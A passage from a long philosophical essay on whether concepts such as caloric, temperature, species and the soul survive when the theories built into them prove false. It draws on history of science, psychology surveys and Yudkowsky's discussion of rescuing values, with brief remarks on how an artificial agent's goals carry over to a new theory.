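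Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, collects evidence that many scientists who used the fluid theory of heat were not firmly committed to it. Black told his students that nobody had a proper theory of what heat is. Lavoisier and Laplace declined to choose between the fluid theory and the theory that heat is motion, and suggested that both might be right. Carnot wrote that the theory he relied on did not seem to be of "unquestionable solidity". Stanford, however, gives evidence that Lavoisier could hardly think about heat without assuming a special fluid. A fair-minded researcher at the time might have put the fluid among what David Papineau calls "perhaps" assumptions, whose status nobody has settled. In that case, the criterion yields no prediction about caloric, its best-known example.

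### If physicists had kept the word

An 1820 dictionary of chemistry, which Norsen quotes, defines caloric as the agent held responsible for heat and combustion, and adds that chemists "hypothetically" regard it as a fluid. Under that definition, chemists could have discovered that caloric was the motion of molecules. But James Clerk Maxwell later explained that the word had come to suggest a fluid so strongly that nobody could use it neutrally any more. A researcher applying the criterion in 1820 might therefore have predicted that the concept would survive, while one applying it fifty years later might have predicted that it would collapse.

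The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* applies the causal account of reference to "electricity", so that rival theories of electricity are all about the same thing. The same account could have been applied to "caloric" as it was defined in 1820.

Myrvold thinks such accidents of language have misled philosophers into treating caloric as a clear case of something science abandoned, so he asks what we would say if physicists had kept the word.

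The word "caloric" could have survived as a name for entropy. Callendar called entropy "merely caloric under another name" and wanted physicists to go back to the old name. He proposed a unit, the carnot, for the amount of caloric that yields one joule of work in an ideal engine per degree of temperature difference. He complained that students find entropy unreal, and thought they would understand it better if they met it as the thing that runs down a temperature gradient and drives an engine.

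If physicists had adopted Callendar's proposal, textbooks might now say that caloric isn't a fluid, that engines at best conserve it, and that friction creates it. Philosophers would probably cite it as a concept that survived the loss of a false theory. Physicists could instead have used the name for heat energy. Black's mixing calculations would then be about caloric, and students would learn that Carnot was wrong to think all of it reached the condenser.

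Keeping the word "caloric" would have meant choosing between two quantities that people had treated as one, and either choice would have made some of the old claims false. Under either choice, it would still have been wrong to predict that a piece of metal eventually runs out of heat if someone keeps boring it. But we can still do much of what people did with the concept, such as predict the temperature of mixtures, explain why a warm body expands and calculate the limits of an engine. Judged by which inferences, explanations and practical uses survived, caloric is a mixed case rather than a clear collapse.

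Physicists kept the word "heat", which may have hidden a change in its meaning. In modern physics, heat is energy moving from one body to another because of a temperature difference, so strictly speaking a hot stove doesn't contain any. Romer, in *Heat Is Not a Noun*, complains that the noun still corrupts people's thinking. He has never met anyone tempted to regard work as a substance or to speak of a system's "work content", but people easily make that mistake about heat.

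### Temperature was not free of theory

Temperature has always been more than a measure of how hot things feel. After a winter night outside, a block of metal feels colder than a block of wood at the same temperature. Norsen argues that people acquired the concept of temperature only after they had thermometers, in the early seventeenth century. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used one to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. To accept this result, people had to believe that the thermometer was responding to one particular property of the water, and that this property was only one of the things that affect how warm the water feels.

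They also had to decide which thermometers to trust. To mark a scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils. But the boiling point changes with air pressure, so it is fixed only at a specified pressure. And a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer marked to agree at both points still disagree in between, because the two liquids don't expand in proportion to each other.

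Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, shows how hard it was to overcome these problems. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers with mixtures of hot and cold water much like the one above, in which a good thermometer should read 40 °C. But that calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, and nobody could check this without a thermometer they already trusted. In the 1840s Regnault avoided the problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, and this test led him to prefer air thermometers. As Chang observes, thermometers became fairly reliable and precise before anyone could say with confidence what they measured.

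Regnault's test did not show that air was the right standard. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, pointed out that any scale based on a particular substance was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points". He proposed basing the scale on Carnot's ideal engine, since its efficiency doesn't depend on its working substance. Lunn notes that Kelvin could do this without assuming that heat and work are equivalent. The idea of an absolute scale therefore came from Carnot's theory while it was still stated in terms of caloric.

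Kelvin first suggested that every degree should represent the same efficiency, which would put absolute zero infinitely far down the scale. By 1854 he preferred a scale on which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. This agreed closely with air thermometers, and physicists still use it. Norsen isn't impressed by either scale, because Kelvin could have based one on any formula he liked. At most, Kelvin showed that nature doesn't fix the size of a degree. But people's judgements about which of two objects was hotter stayed the same whichever scale he chose.

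Caloric theorists thought temperature was roughly the density of caloric in a body, excluding latent caloric. This was as false as their view of heat, but the concept of temperature survived. According to Norsen, it survived because supporters of the fluid and motion theories agreed about the temperature of particular objects and how to measure it, and disagreed only about its underlying nature. The density theory was a collateral belief, and there was evidence of this well before the caloric theory failed.

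Caloric and temperature therefore both had a real regularity behind them, and both came with a false theory, but people kept only one of the words. The criterion in its simple form cannot explain this. A more careful form could explain it by treating the fluid as a core commitment of "caloric" and only a collateral belief about temperature. That is plausible for temperature but doubtful for caloric, given how many people kept an open mind about the fluid.

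### New definitions and negative temperatures

Temperature went on to survive two more changes of theory. In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its moving molecules. Later they defined it in terms of entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann had shown that the entropy $S$ of a system depends on the number $g$ of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale:

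$$S = k \log g,$$

where $k$ is a constant. The temperature is then given by

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{dS}{dE},$$

where $E$ is the energy and the volume stays fixed. A body is cold if a little extra energy greatly increases its entropy. This explains why heat flows from hot to cold. The cold body gains more entropy than the hot one loses, so there are far more arrangements in which the energy has moved across.

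The new definition includes the old one. In a simple gas of $N$ molecules, $g$ is proportional to $E^{3N/2}$, so $dS/dE = 3Nk/2E$. Setting this equal to $1/T$ gives an average energy per molecule of $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$, as in the earlier theory.

It also gives a temperature to things that don't consist of molecules, such as radiation. An encyclopaedia of 1892, which Norsen cites in a footnote, had called the phrase "temperature of space" meaningless, on the grounds that only matter can have a true temperature. This matters for the criterion because an educated user of the concept had stated in advance what he took to be a condition for applying it. Max Planck's work on radiation showed that the condition was wrong, and physicists dropped it and kept the concept. Relying on the encyclopaedia to list the core commitments of "temperature" would have been the same kind of mistake as relying on Maxwell's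 view of the ether.

Paul Feyerabend thought the meaning of "temperature" had changed. On the older theory, heat can never flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, but on the statistical theory it occasionally can, so he concluded that the two theories have incommensurable concepts of temperature. Norsen answers that the theories contradict each other about the law of heat flow. When physicists say that heat can sometimes flow from a colder body to a hotter one, they are using "colder" and "hotter" in the old sense.

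The definition also makes some temperatures negative, even on the absolute scale. In a system of ten atoms that can each hold either one unit of energy or none, there are 45 ways to distribute two units and 120 ways to distribute three. Adding energy therefore raises the entropy, and the temperature is positive. The number of ways reaches its maximum of 252 at five units and then falls, from 120 with seven units to 45 with eight. Adding energy now lowers the entropy, so the temperature is negative. In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such a state in the nuclei of a crystal.

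A system with a negative temperature is hotter than anything with a positive temperature. If it touches an ordinary gas, energy flows from the system into the gas, because both gain entropy. Votsis and Schurz treat it as true by definition that no temperature is below absolute zero, because kinetic energy can't be negative. They are right if "below" means "colder", but wrong if it means "with a lower number", and then their reason doesn't apply, since the energy of these nuclei isn't kinetic.

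For most purposes this makes no difference. De Blanc's agent, whose goal is to hold a region at a particular temperature, could carry on as before. But suppose designers want an agent to keep a sample as cold as possible, and they write its goal as "make $T$ as small as possible". Until the agent learns about negative temperatures, the two goals are the same. Afterwards, if the sample has an upper limit on its energy, the agent would rank a state at −5 kelvin above one at 1 kelvin, and would make the sample hotter than any object at a positive temperature. The designers could prevent this by ranking states by the direction heat flows between them.

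## Living kinds as a test case: species and essences

When physicists stopped believing that heat is a fluid, they dropped the word "caloric". According to most textbooks, Charles Darwin's theory of evolution showed that earlier naturalists were wrong about what a species is, yet biologists still talk about species. If the textbooks are right, the concept of species has survived the loss of a false theory that was built into it.

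### The claim that species have essences

Philosophers call the earlier theory essentialism. It treats species much as chemists treat elements. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, no other atom does, and this structure explains why gold melts at the temperature it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* divides the theory into three claims, which for tigers would be:

- **Membership:** All tigers share a certain property, and nothing else has it.
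- **Explanation:** That property causes the traits that are typical of tigers, such as stripes.
- **Prediction:** Anyone who knew what the property was could use it to explain and predict those traits.

Traditionally, the property also had to be intrinsic, meaning a tiger has it because of its own make-up and not its relations to other animals.

### How evolution counts against essences

Hull (1965), in *The effect of essentialism on taxonomy*, attacked the first claim. Mutation, the reshuffling of genes and chance can remove any trait from a future tiger, and a single tiger without the trait would show that it wasn't essential. A trait is also unlikely to stay unique to one species, because related species inherit many of the same genes and distant ones can evolve similar traits, as primates and pandas both evolved opposable thumbs. An essential trait would have to occur in every tiger that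 ever lives and in no other species in the history of life, which is possible, but nothing in biology makes it likely.

Hull also argued that essences require sharp boundaries between species. One species usually turns into another over many generations, and there is no principled way to say which generation was the first of the new species. This is a weaker argument, because a defender of essences could say that having an essence is a matter of degree.

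Essentialists could also account for the tiger without stripes by saying that it had the same nature as other tigers but that something had interfered with its development. Elliott Sober called this the "natural state model" in 1980. *Winsor's Challenge to the "Essentialism Story" in Biology* (Yamamoto 2012) compares it to Newton's first law, under which a body keeps the same velocity unless a force acts on it. With this model, an essentialist can accept any amount of variation, so Hull's appeal to missing traits doesn't refute the theory.

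Sober's own objection is that biologists no longer need natural states. He traces the change to Francis Galton, who began to treat variation as having its own laws and explained the variety in one generation by the variety in earlier ones. Biologists now grow genetically identical plants in different conditions and plot their height against the conditions. No point on the curve is the plant's natural height, with the others as distortions of it. Biologists explain the variety in a population by the genes it contains and the forces that change how common each gene is.

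On Sober's account, essences disappeared from biology because they no longer explained anything, not because an experiment contradicted them. An auditor who applied the criterion by looking only for false claims might miss a concept about to become unnecessary.

### Whether earlier naturalists were essentialists

The textbook history comes largely from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In the 1950s, Mayr argued that earlier naturalists engaged in "typological thinking", treating varying individuals as imperfect copies of a fixed type. He contrasted this with Darwin's "population thinking", which holds that "only the variation is real". Abrams (2025), in *Biological Essentialism*, still describes belief in shared, distinct essences as common before Darwin.

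The historian Mary Winsor thinks this history is a myth. A theory of essences should lead people to define each group by properties that all its members have, but she found that naturalists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often used looser methods:

- **Clusters:** Suppose one plant has hairy leaves and five petals, another has hairy leaves and red berries, and a third has five petals and red berries. A naturalist could put them in one group by requiring any two of the three features, although no feature occurs in all of them.
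- **Chains:** In one nineteenth-century botany textbook, each group clearly resembled the next, but by the end of the series nothing remained of the features that the first group had.
- **Exemplars:** Carl Linnaeus and Georges Cuvier could add a new member to a group because it resembled a chosen example in most respects, without giving any one feature special weight.

Winsor (2006), in *Linnaeus's Biology Was Not Essentialist*, argues that Linnaeus used "essential" to mean only "taxonomically useful", since he applied the word to a feature that let people quickly tell one genus from the others. She also finds no evidence that he ever studied logic, which undermines the claim that he took his method from medieval followers of Aristotle.

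Yamamoto defends Mayr's history, arguing that the important change was in how people explained variation, whereas Winsor's evidence is mostly about how they defined groups. A naturalist could sort plants by clusters of features and still believe each kind had a hidden nature. Much of her evidence also concerns genera and larger groups, so it bears less on species. Yamamoto adds that historians would need to study biologists as a community, not just a few famous ones.

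Whether "species" counts for or against the criterion depends on what naturalists meant by the word. If Mayr is right that essences were a core commitment, the concept should have collapsed, and its survival is a counterexample. If Winsor is right that the experts' concept was largely descriptive all along, its survival is what the criterion predicts.

Linnaeus provides evidence from before Darwin that doesn't depend on guessing what naturalists had in mind. He at first believed that God had created every species, but gave this up when he thought he had found a new species that had arisen from a cross between two others. He could have decided that the new plant wasn't a species, or that there were no species, but he revised his account of where species come from. This suggests that, for Linnaeus at least, the fixed origin of species was a collateral belief rather than part of the concept.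 The case tells us less about essences, because a hybrid could have an essence too.

### What replaced the essence

The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that essences were supposed to both determine which organisms belonged to a species and explain their typical traits. On his account, an organism belongs to a species because of its relations to other organisms, such as common descent, but has its typical traits because of its genes and the environment in which it develops. Caloric similarly turned out to combine two things, energy and entropy.

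Biologists disagree about which relations matter. They have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, of which three are especially prominent:

- **Interbreeding:** A species is a group of organisms that can breed with each other and produce fertile offspring.
- **Ancestry:** A species is a group of organisms with a unique common ancestry.
- **Niche:** A species is a group of organisms that share a distinct way of living in their environment.

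Michael Ghiselin and David Hull concluded that a species is more like a single large individual than a kind. Organisms are parts of it, as people are members of a family, and resemblance alone doesn't make them so. Sober's example is a Martian animal that has stripes and eats meat. It would not be a tiger, however closely it resembled one, because it doesn't descend from tigers. A stripeless mutant born to tigers would still be a tiger. By contrast, a lump of metal from Mars with 79 protons in each atom would be gold.

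Richard Boyd wanted to keep the idea that species are natural kinds but drop the idea that they have essences. On his account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causes keep them together. Dogs interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar pressures from their environment, so most dogs have four legs. Someone who learns that Lizzy is a dog can therefore predict that she has four legs and be right much more often than chance. But an animal doesn't need any particular property to be a dog. Boyd's account preserves most of what people used the old concept for and explains why such predictions work.

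Boyd's account has its own difficulties. Many differences within a species are as stable as the similarities, such as those between males and females or between a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes. When similarity and ancestry conflict, Boyd classifies by similarity, whereas most taxonomists go by ancestry.

Michael Devitt, who also argued with Stich about reference, thinks biologists and philosophers gave up on essences too soon. *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008) argues that a species has an essence that is at least partly intrinsic and mostly genetic. Devitt first asks why zebras have stripes. He argues that ancestry can't be the whole answer, because something inside each zebra has to produce the stripes. He then asks what makes an animal a zebra. Saying that it can breed with other zebras doesn't explain what makes those animals zebras. Devitt thinks the usual definitions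 of a species don't help, because they cover what makes a group a species and not what makes an animal a zebra. In *Historical Biological Essentialism* (2018), he accepts that ancestry is part of the essence but argues that the historical part requires an intrinsic part too.

Marc Ereshefsky agrees that a full explanation of stripes must mention what happens inside a zebra embryo. But some zebras lack the mechanism that makes stripes, and cats and other mammals have it, so it can't determine which animals are zebras. He illustrates the point with ring species, whose populations form a ring. Animals from neighbouring populations can mate, but those from distant parts of the ring can't, because their reproductive mechanisms differ. An animal could have had another population's mechanism and still have belonged to the same species, as long as it remained part of the same lineage.

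Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, replies to the objections that his view conflicts with biological variation and adds needless metaphysics to biology. Ereshefsky has the better case on species membership, since the mechanisms inside animals don't line up with the boundaries between species. Devitt is right that biologists still need something intrinsic to explain traits. But an essence that only explains traits is much weaker than the one in the original theory, because it no longer has to occur in all tigers and nothing else.

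### Whether there are species at all

Ereshefsky (1998), in *Species Pluralism and Anti-Realism*, goes further and doubts that "species" names a real category. He doesn't doubt that there are tigers or humans. His doubts are about the rank that biologists give to both groups, and they rest on an argument that we can put in three steps:

1. Different processes hold different species together. Interbreeding does so for many animals, but it can't for organisms that reproduce without sex, which are the majority of living things.
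2. All species are lineages, but so are genera and larger groups. Other proposed common features, such as evolving as a unit, also occur in some larger groups.
3. No feature therefore unites all species and distinguishes them from everything else.

The problem is worse for bacteria, which can pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. Different parts of a bacterium's genome therefore have different histories, and biologists draw different species boundaries depending on which genes they use.

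In an 1856 letter, Darwin made fun of naturalists for "trying to define the indefinable", and in *On the Origin of Species* he wrote that people use "species" as a term of convenience that doesn't differ essentially from "variety". But he insisted that the groups themselves, unlike constellations, were not arbitrary.

Brigandt (2003), in *Species pluralism does not imply species eliminativism*, accepts that there are several kinds of species but wants to keep the general concept. He calls it an investigative kind concept, one that researchers can use to study something before they know what unites it. W. Ford Doolittle and a colleague have since argued that the general concept helps biologists organise their study of the various processes that produce separate groups of organisms. These replies show that the concept is useful, which Ereshefsky could accept, but they don't identify a feature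 that all species share.

The dispute has practical consequences because many environmental laws are about species. Definitions that use ancestry tend to divide organisms into more species than the interbreeding definition does, so conservationists would have to spread the same money across more species. Some biologists recommend the interbreeding definition partly for this reason. For an agent that wants to save as many species as possible, success depends on a definition that biologists haven't settled, though an agent that wants to save the tiger can ignore the debate.

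### What ordinary people assume

Psychologists have studied whether people who aren't biologists believe in essences. Frank Keil told children a story in which someone makes a raccoon look exactly like a skunk, with a white stripe, and implants glands that make it smell. He then asked whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. In another story, a tire became a shoe. In a demonstration of Keil's method by the video journal JoVE, a child scores 3 for saying that the animal is still a raccoon and 2 for being unsure.

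The larger the change, the younger children are when they first deny that an animal can become something else. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, reports that by four or five, children say that a porcupine made to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. By seven or eight, they also say that a raccoon can't turn into a skunk.

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, asked about two dozen three-year-olds and about as many four-year-olds to compare pictures. In one set, children saw a pig, a piggy bank and a cow, and had to say which of the other two looked most like the pig and which had the same kinds of insides. There were six sets with two questions each, so guessing would give an average of 6 correct answers out of 12. Three-year-olds averaged 6.96, which was only slightly better than chance, though the difference was statistically reliable. Four-year-olds averaged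 8.80. The younger children were as likely to say that the pig looked like the cow as to say that it had the same insides as the piggy bank, so their mistakes didn't all come from trusting appearances.

This experiment shows that young children distinguish insides from outsides, but they could do that without believing in essences. Gelman and Wellman's other experiments come closer to showing such a belief. In one, preschool children had to say whether a kangaroo raised among goats would be good at hopping or climbing, and they consistently chose hopping.

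But the children are right about the kangaroo. It inherited its legs from other kangaroos, and biologists would say the altered raccoon is still a raccoon because its parents were. Most of these tasks can't distinguish people who believe in a shared inner essence from people who go by ancestry and inherited traits. Lance Rips tested adults with a story about a bird-like animal that came to look like an insect after an accident. On average, they judged it still more likely to be a bird than an insect. But the animal in the story could still mate with its own kind and produce normal young, so anyone who used the interbreeding definition would have given the same answer. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, adapted Rips's method to compare strict essentialism with a view like Boyd's, on which causes hold the typical features together.

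A better test would use something like Sober's Martian tiger, which is the same inside as Earth tigers but has a different ancestry. People who think it is a tiger would be relying on its inner nature.

Other results do suggest that people hold parts of the false theory. One child in Gelman's studies said that all dogs have the same stuff inside them, whatever their color. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2019) studied 669 people, from five-year-olds to adults, in *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* Young children thought that extreme animals, such as the fastest cheetah, were the most representative of their kind, but this changed with age. The young children's answers resemble the natural state model, in which ordinary animals fall short of an ideal.

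Gelman thinks essentialism misdescribes species. But she calls the essence a placeholder, because people believe that something inside an animal makes it what it is without knowing what that thing is. A belief this vague is hard to refute, because someone who learns about genes can decide they meant genes all along, even though no set of genes does everything an essence was supposed to do.

Evidence about social groups suggests that belief in essences can change while the concept stays. Children in the United States became more likely to essentialise race as they grew older, while children in Israel became less likely to, and neither group stopped recognising races. This may not apply to animals, since researchers have found essentialism about animals in every culture they have compared.

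Adults don't always go by hidden properties, either. Tobia (2017) reports experiments based on Putnam's Twin Earth story, where the liquid called "water" isn't H₂O. Putnam held that this liquid isn't water, but participants used two opposing criteria, one based on deep causal properties and the other on surface features, and the context affected which one they applied. The same pattern appeared with genetically modified organisms and among graduate students at elite universities. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* likewise concludes that such flexibility is hard to reconcile with a fixed belief in essences. This flexibility would also explain why so few people felt they had to give up a word when they learned about evolution, since they could still go by surface features if the hidden property turned out not to exist.

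### Choosing which concept to audit

The result of applying the criterion here depends largely on which concept is tested. "Tiger" has survived, since people can still use it to infer that a tiger probably has stripes, to explain why, and to avoid tigers. "Species" has survived as a word, but Ereshefsky thinks the category is empty. "The essence of the tiger" has mostly collapsed, although Devitt would keep part of it.

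The choice between "heat" and "caloric" matters in the same way. Chemists had a separate word for the supposed cause of heat, as philosophers did with "essence", so they could discard "caloric" and keep "heat". A defender of the criterion who knows how each case ended can always choose the false theory's name to show a collapse and the phenomenon's name to show a survival.

A concept with only one name, such as "atom", can survive or collapse depending on which description we audit. The word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and in a lecture of 1873 James Clerk Maxwell defined an atom as a body that cannot be cut in two. In 1897 J. J. Thomson found that atoms contain much lighter particles, now called electrons. Physicists concluded that atoms have parts, rather than that there are no atoms, because chemists had been using the word for the smallest portion of an element that takes part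 in reactions, and what they had worked out about how those portions combine was still correct. The concept survived if we audit "smallest portion of an element", but gold atoms never fit the description "piece of matter that nothing can divide", for which the best candidates today are particles such as electrons and quarks. An auditor who relied on Maxwell's definition would have wrongly predicted that the chemists' concept would collapse.

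An auditor should fix the concept in advance to avoid choosing with hindsight. For a goal, the best guide is what its owner would count as success. Suppose the managers of a nature reserve say they want to preserve the tiger. The auditor could ask them to imagine that, over many generations, the tigers on the reserve lose their stripes. If the managers would be satisfied because the lineage has continued, or disappointed because they like stripes, their goal doesn't depend on an essence. But if they would object that these animals had lost the true nature of the tiger, their goal does depend on an essence, which tigers never had.

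## Souls and gods: what happens to values built on a false belief

The managers of a nature reserve can say what would count as success, because there are tigers for them to preserve. It is harder to help someone whose values refer to something that doesn't exist. Suppose an eighteenth-century altruist, deciding whether to give up meat, asks a modern scientist whether animals have souls. The scientist doesn't believe in souls, so the literal answer is no. But the altruist believes people have souls, and would conclude from this answer that animals matter much less than people, which the scientist didn't mean.

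To be helpful, the scientist has to guess what the altruist cares about. The best short answer is yes if the altruist is worried that animals suffer, and no if the altruist wants to know whether a slaughtered calf will go to heaven. The scientist could instead explain why "soul" is the wrong word and describe modern theories about which beings matter morally, but few people would listen long enough. The modern theories may be confused too, because anyone who replaces "soul" with "suffering" has to say what suffering is, and nobody has a settled account of conscious experience.

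### What people think a soul is

Most Americans would still understand the altruist's question. Pew Research Center's *Spirituality Among Americans*, based on a 2023 survey, reports that 83% of adults believe people have a soul or spirit as well as a body, and 57% believe animals can have spirits or spiritual energies. Evangelical Protestants (45%) and atheists (33%) were the least likely to say this about animals. Many evangelicals seem to think that only humans have spirits, while most atheists think that neither humans nor animals do, so the altruist should draw different conclusions from an evangelical's "no" and an atheist's.

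The belief is also common elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* covers three dozen countries, and in most of them at least half of adults said animals can have spirits. Religion News Service's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries* (2025) gives the median as 62%.

These surveys don't show what people think a soul is like. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 318 Americans to imagine that a man's soul had moved into a new body with none of his original traits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that he would still have each of 66 traits.

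| Kind of trait | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Moral traits, such as honesty | 4.73 |
| Memories | 4.21 |
| Desires and preferences | 4.14 |
| Perception, such as colour blindness | 2.36 |
| Bodily traits, such as fingerprints | 2.19 |

People who didn't believe in souls ranked the five kinds of trait in the same order as people who did. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025. The agreement between believers and nonbelievers doesn't show that nonbelievers still value souls. They may know the concept well from films and novels in which people swap bodies, and they can understand it without accepting it.

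If the altruist also thinks of the soul mainly as moral character, the scientist shouldn't be quick to assume that the question is about suffering, since a pig can suffer without being honest or dishonest. But the traits people expect a soul to carry with it may not be the reason they want to protect a being that has one.

Beliefs about souls seem to be connected with people's views on practical questions. Researchers interviewed a large and varied group of adults and found that beliefs about the soul, but not beliefs about the mind, were associated with judgements about stem cell research, cloning and life support for patients in a persistent vegetative state. *The essence of soul concepts* (2012) reports a link between soul concepts and ethical reasoning among 419 students, whatever their religious affiliation.

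### Values after the belief has gone

Buddhist philosophers argue that people fear death because they wrongly believe in a self that lasts throughout life. The philosopher Derek Parfit likewise thought that giving up this belief should make us less afraid of death and more concerned about other people.

*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who reject a lasting self fear death less, comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, the monastics' average agreement that they had an unchanging core self was 1.71, compared with 5.38 for the Hindus and 5.45 for the Americans. Asked how they coped with the prospect of death, 95% of the monastics ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time anyway. The researchers therefore expected the monastics to fear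 death least, but they feared it significantly more than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

The monastics' training may have made them think about death more often, so we can't conclude that denying the self makes people more afraid. But the result counts against the idea that a fear or value disappears once people reject the belief that philosophers think it rests on. The fear may never have depended on that belief, or the monastics may sincerely deny the self and still feel that they have one.

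*Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation, describes research on people who leave religion. They tend to fall between the religious and the never religious in how much they care about harm, loyalty, authority and purity. In a second project, the researchers questioned the same young Americans several times over 10 to 11 years. Those who had left religion valued security, conformity and tradition less than those who stayed, but more than those who had never been religious. This "religious residue" was strongest among former evangelicals and faded with time.

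Other values changed more. Gayman (2021), in *'Residue effect'*, reports that people who had left religion were more likely than the never religious to value self-direction, pleasure and achievement. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples totalling 11,017 people from three countries. Leavers had more liberal views than religious people and, in the pooled adult samples, than people who had never been religious. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a survey of 1,304 American adults, found no significant differences between the three groups in how much they valued cooperation.

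It is also hard to tell whether losing a belief causes these changes. In *The amoral atheist*, Ståhl (2021) compared believers and disbelievers in the United States and Sweden. Disbelievers cared less about values that hold groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority, but differed little from believers on care and fairness. Ståhl suspects the differences come from whatever led people to disbelieve. For example, people who grew up seeing few others make sacrifices for their faith were less likely to believe and also put less weight on loyalty and authority.

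The research on leavers has a more basic problem for the question about false beliefs, because people can leave a religion and still believe what it teaches. In the 2023 Pew survey, 67% of religiously unaffiliated Americans believed that people have a soul or spirit. Only 20% of the leavers in the survey about cooperation said they had once been deeply committed. The researchers also asked mostly about values that don't require belief in a god, such as loyalty. Their results suggest that many ordinary values survive the loss of a religious identity, but we can learn little from them about someone whose main aim in life was to do God's will.

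### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky gives advice to people who discover that something they value doesn't consist of what they thought. He says they should, by default, feel the same way about whatever it does consist of, though he doesn't predict that they will.

The main example is imaginary. Suppose people wanted the world to be warm for its own sake, just as we want our friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Then scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles bumping into each other doesn't give people any warm feelings, so some of them decide that warmth was an illusion, and they despair.

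Yudkowsky thinks these people have confused the fact that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe with the odd value judgement that only a basic ingredient could be worth caring about. Thinking of heat as moving particles stirs no feeling in people because human emotions respond to the picture of the world we are born with, in which warmth has no parts. They can correct for this by deliberately imagining warmth whenever they think about the particles. Nobody despairs on learning that a sock is only woven threads, because it is easy to see how the threads make up the sock.

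Some rescues are more complicated. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Yudkowsky also has harder cases in mind, including happiness, moral responsibility and the idea that some actions are simply right. To find the least disruptive answer, he suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. Someone who had always known that happiness depends on neurons would probably still want to be happy.

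This test is less helpful for souls. A person who had always known that souls don't exist would probably never have wanted to save any, and might have had quite different aims.

### Three responses to a mistaken theory

The default rule needs something for the valued thing to consist of, and souls don't consist of anything. Yudkowsky deals with this kind of case separately. Suppose the people who liked warmth had also come to believe that heat was caloric fluid, and that the fluid was what made warmth good. When they learn that there is no such fluid, they have three options:

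- **Give up.** They decide that what they valued doesn't exist, and stop caring about warmth.
- **Find the nearest substitute.** They look for whatever most resembles the fluid, perhaps electricity, and value that.
- **Go back to the earlier feeling.** They liked warmth before they had a theory of it, so they drop the theory and keep liking warm things.

Someone who believes that actions are right because God commands them, and then concludes that there is no God, has the same three options. They could despair, look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that, or return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory. Yudkowsky expects most people to find the last option the most attractive and despair the least. Obeying the nearest thing to a god repeats the mistake in the electricity example, which keeps the false idea that a fluid was what mattered and loses the warmth.

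De Blanc's method for translating an agent's goals always takes the second option, because it has to match every new state with some mixture of old ones. The altruist could take any of the three, with different results for animals. If they give up on souls, they may stop worrying about eating meat. If they look for the nearest substitute, few animals will qualify under moral character, but many will under consciousness. If they first asked about souls because they felt sorry for a beaten horse, they can go back to that feeling and ask what else it applies to.

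People can only go back to what they felt before a false belief if there was a time before it. Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom there wasn't, because they are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they find out that she doesn't know everything, they might decide to obey a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to create one who knows more. People aren't born with a theory of the soul, but someone who has thought of others as souls since early childhood may find it almost as hard to say what they would have felt without that belief.

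People who go back to their inborn feelings may also lose values they want to keep. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Some people may have concluded that everyone has rights because they believed God created all souls equal. Babies aren't born believing that everyone has rights, so people who kept only their inborn feelings might not reach that conclusion again.

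Yudkowsky doesn't settle how much of a moral theory to keep. He thinks it may be reasonable to keep any theory we can adapt without an enormous stretch, to drop theories that rest on fragile reasoning, or to keep only the original feelings. The case for keeping a theory is stronger if no factual mistake led to it. His example is Alice, who believes in private property and then wonders whether anyone can own atoms, since her body constantly exchanges them with the air. She can adapt her theory without undoing any earlier step. But he also mentions the argument that most people's explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, in which case we shouldn't try too hard to save them.

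Yudkowsky raises an objection to choosing between the approaches by working out where each one leads and rejecting any result that horrifies us. The ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little we think of a glorious death in battle, but we don't believe their horror should have decided the matter.

### Why consistency cannot choose

Yudkowsky admits that people could consistently take any of these options. Someone who has completely stopped caring about warmth doesn't want to value it, and someone who values the motion of particles as others value warmth is equally content. Neither can persuade the other, just as nobody could persuade most of us to value paperclips for their own sake. Only someone who still has warm feelings and doesn't know what to do with them has a conflict to resolve. Either choice would resolve it, so wanting to be consistent doesn't tell this person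 which to make.

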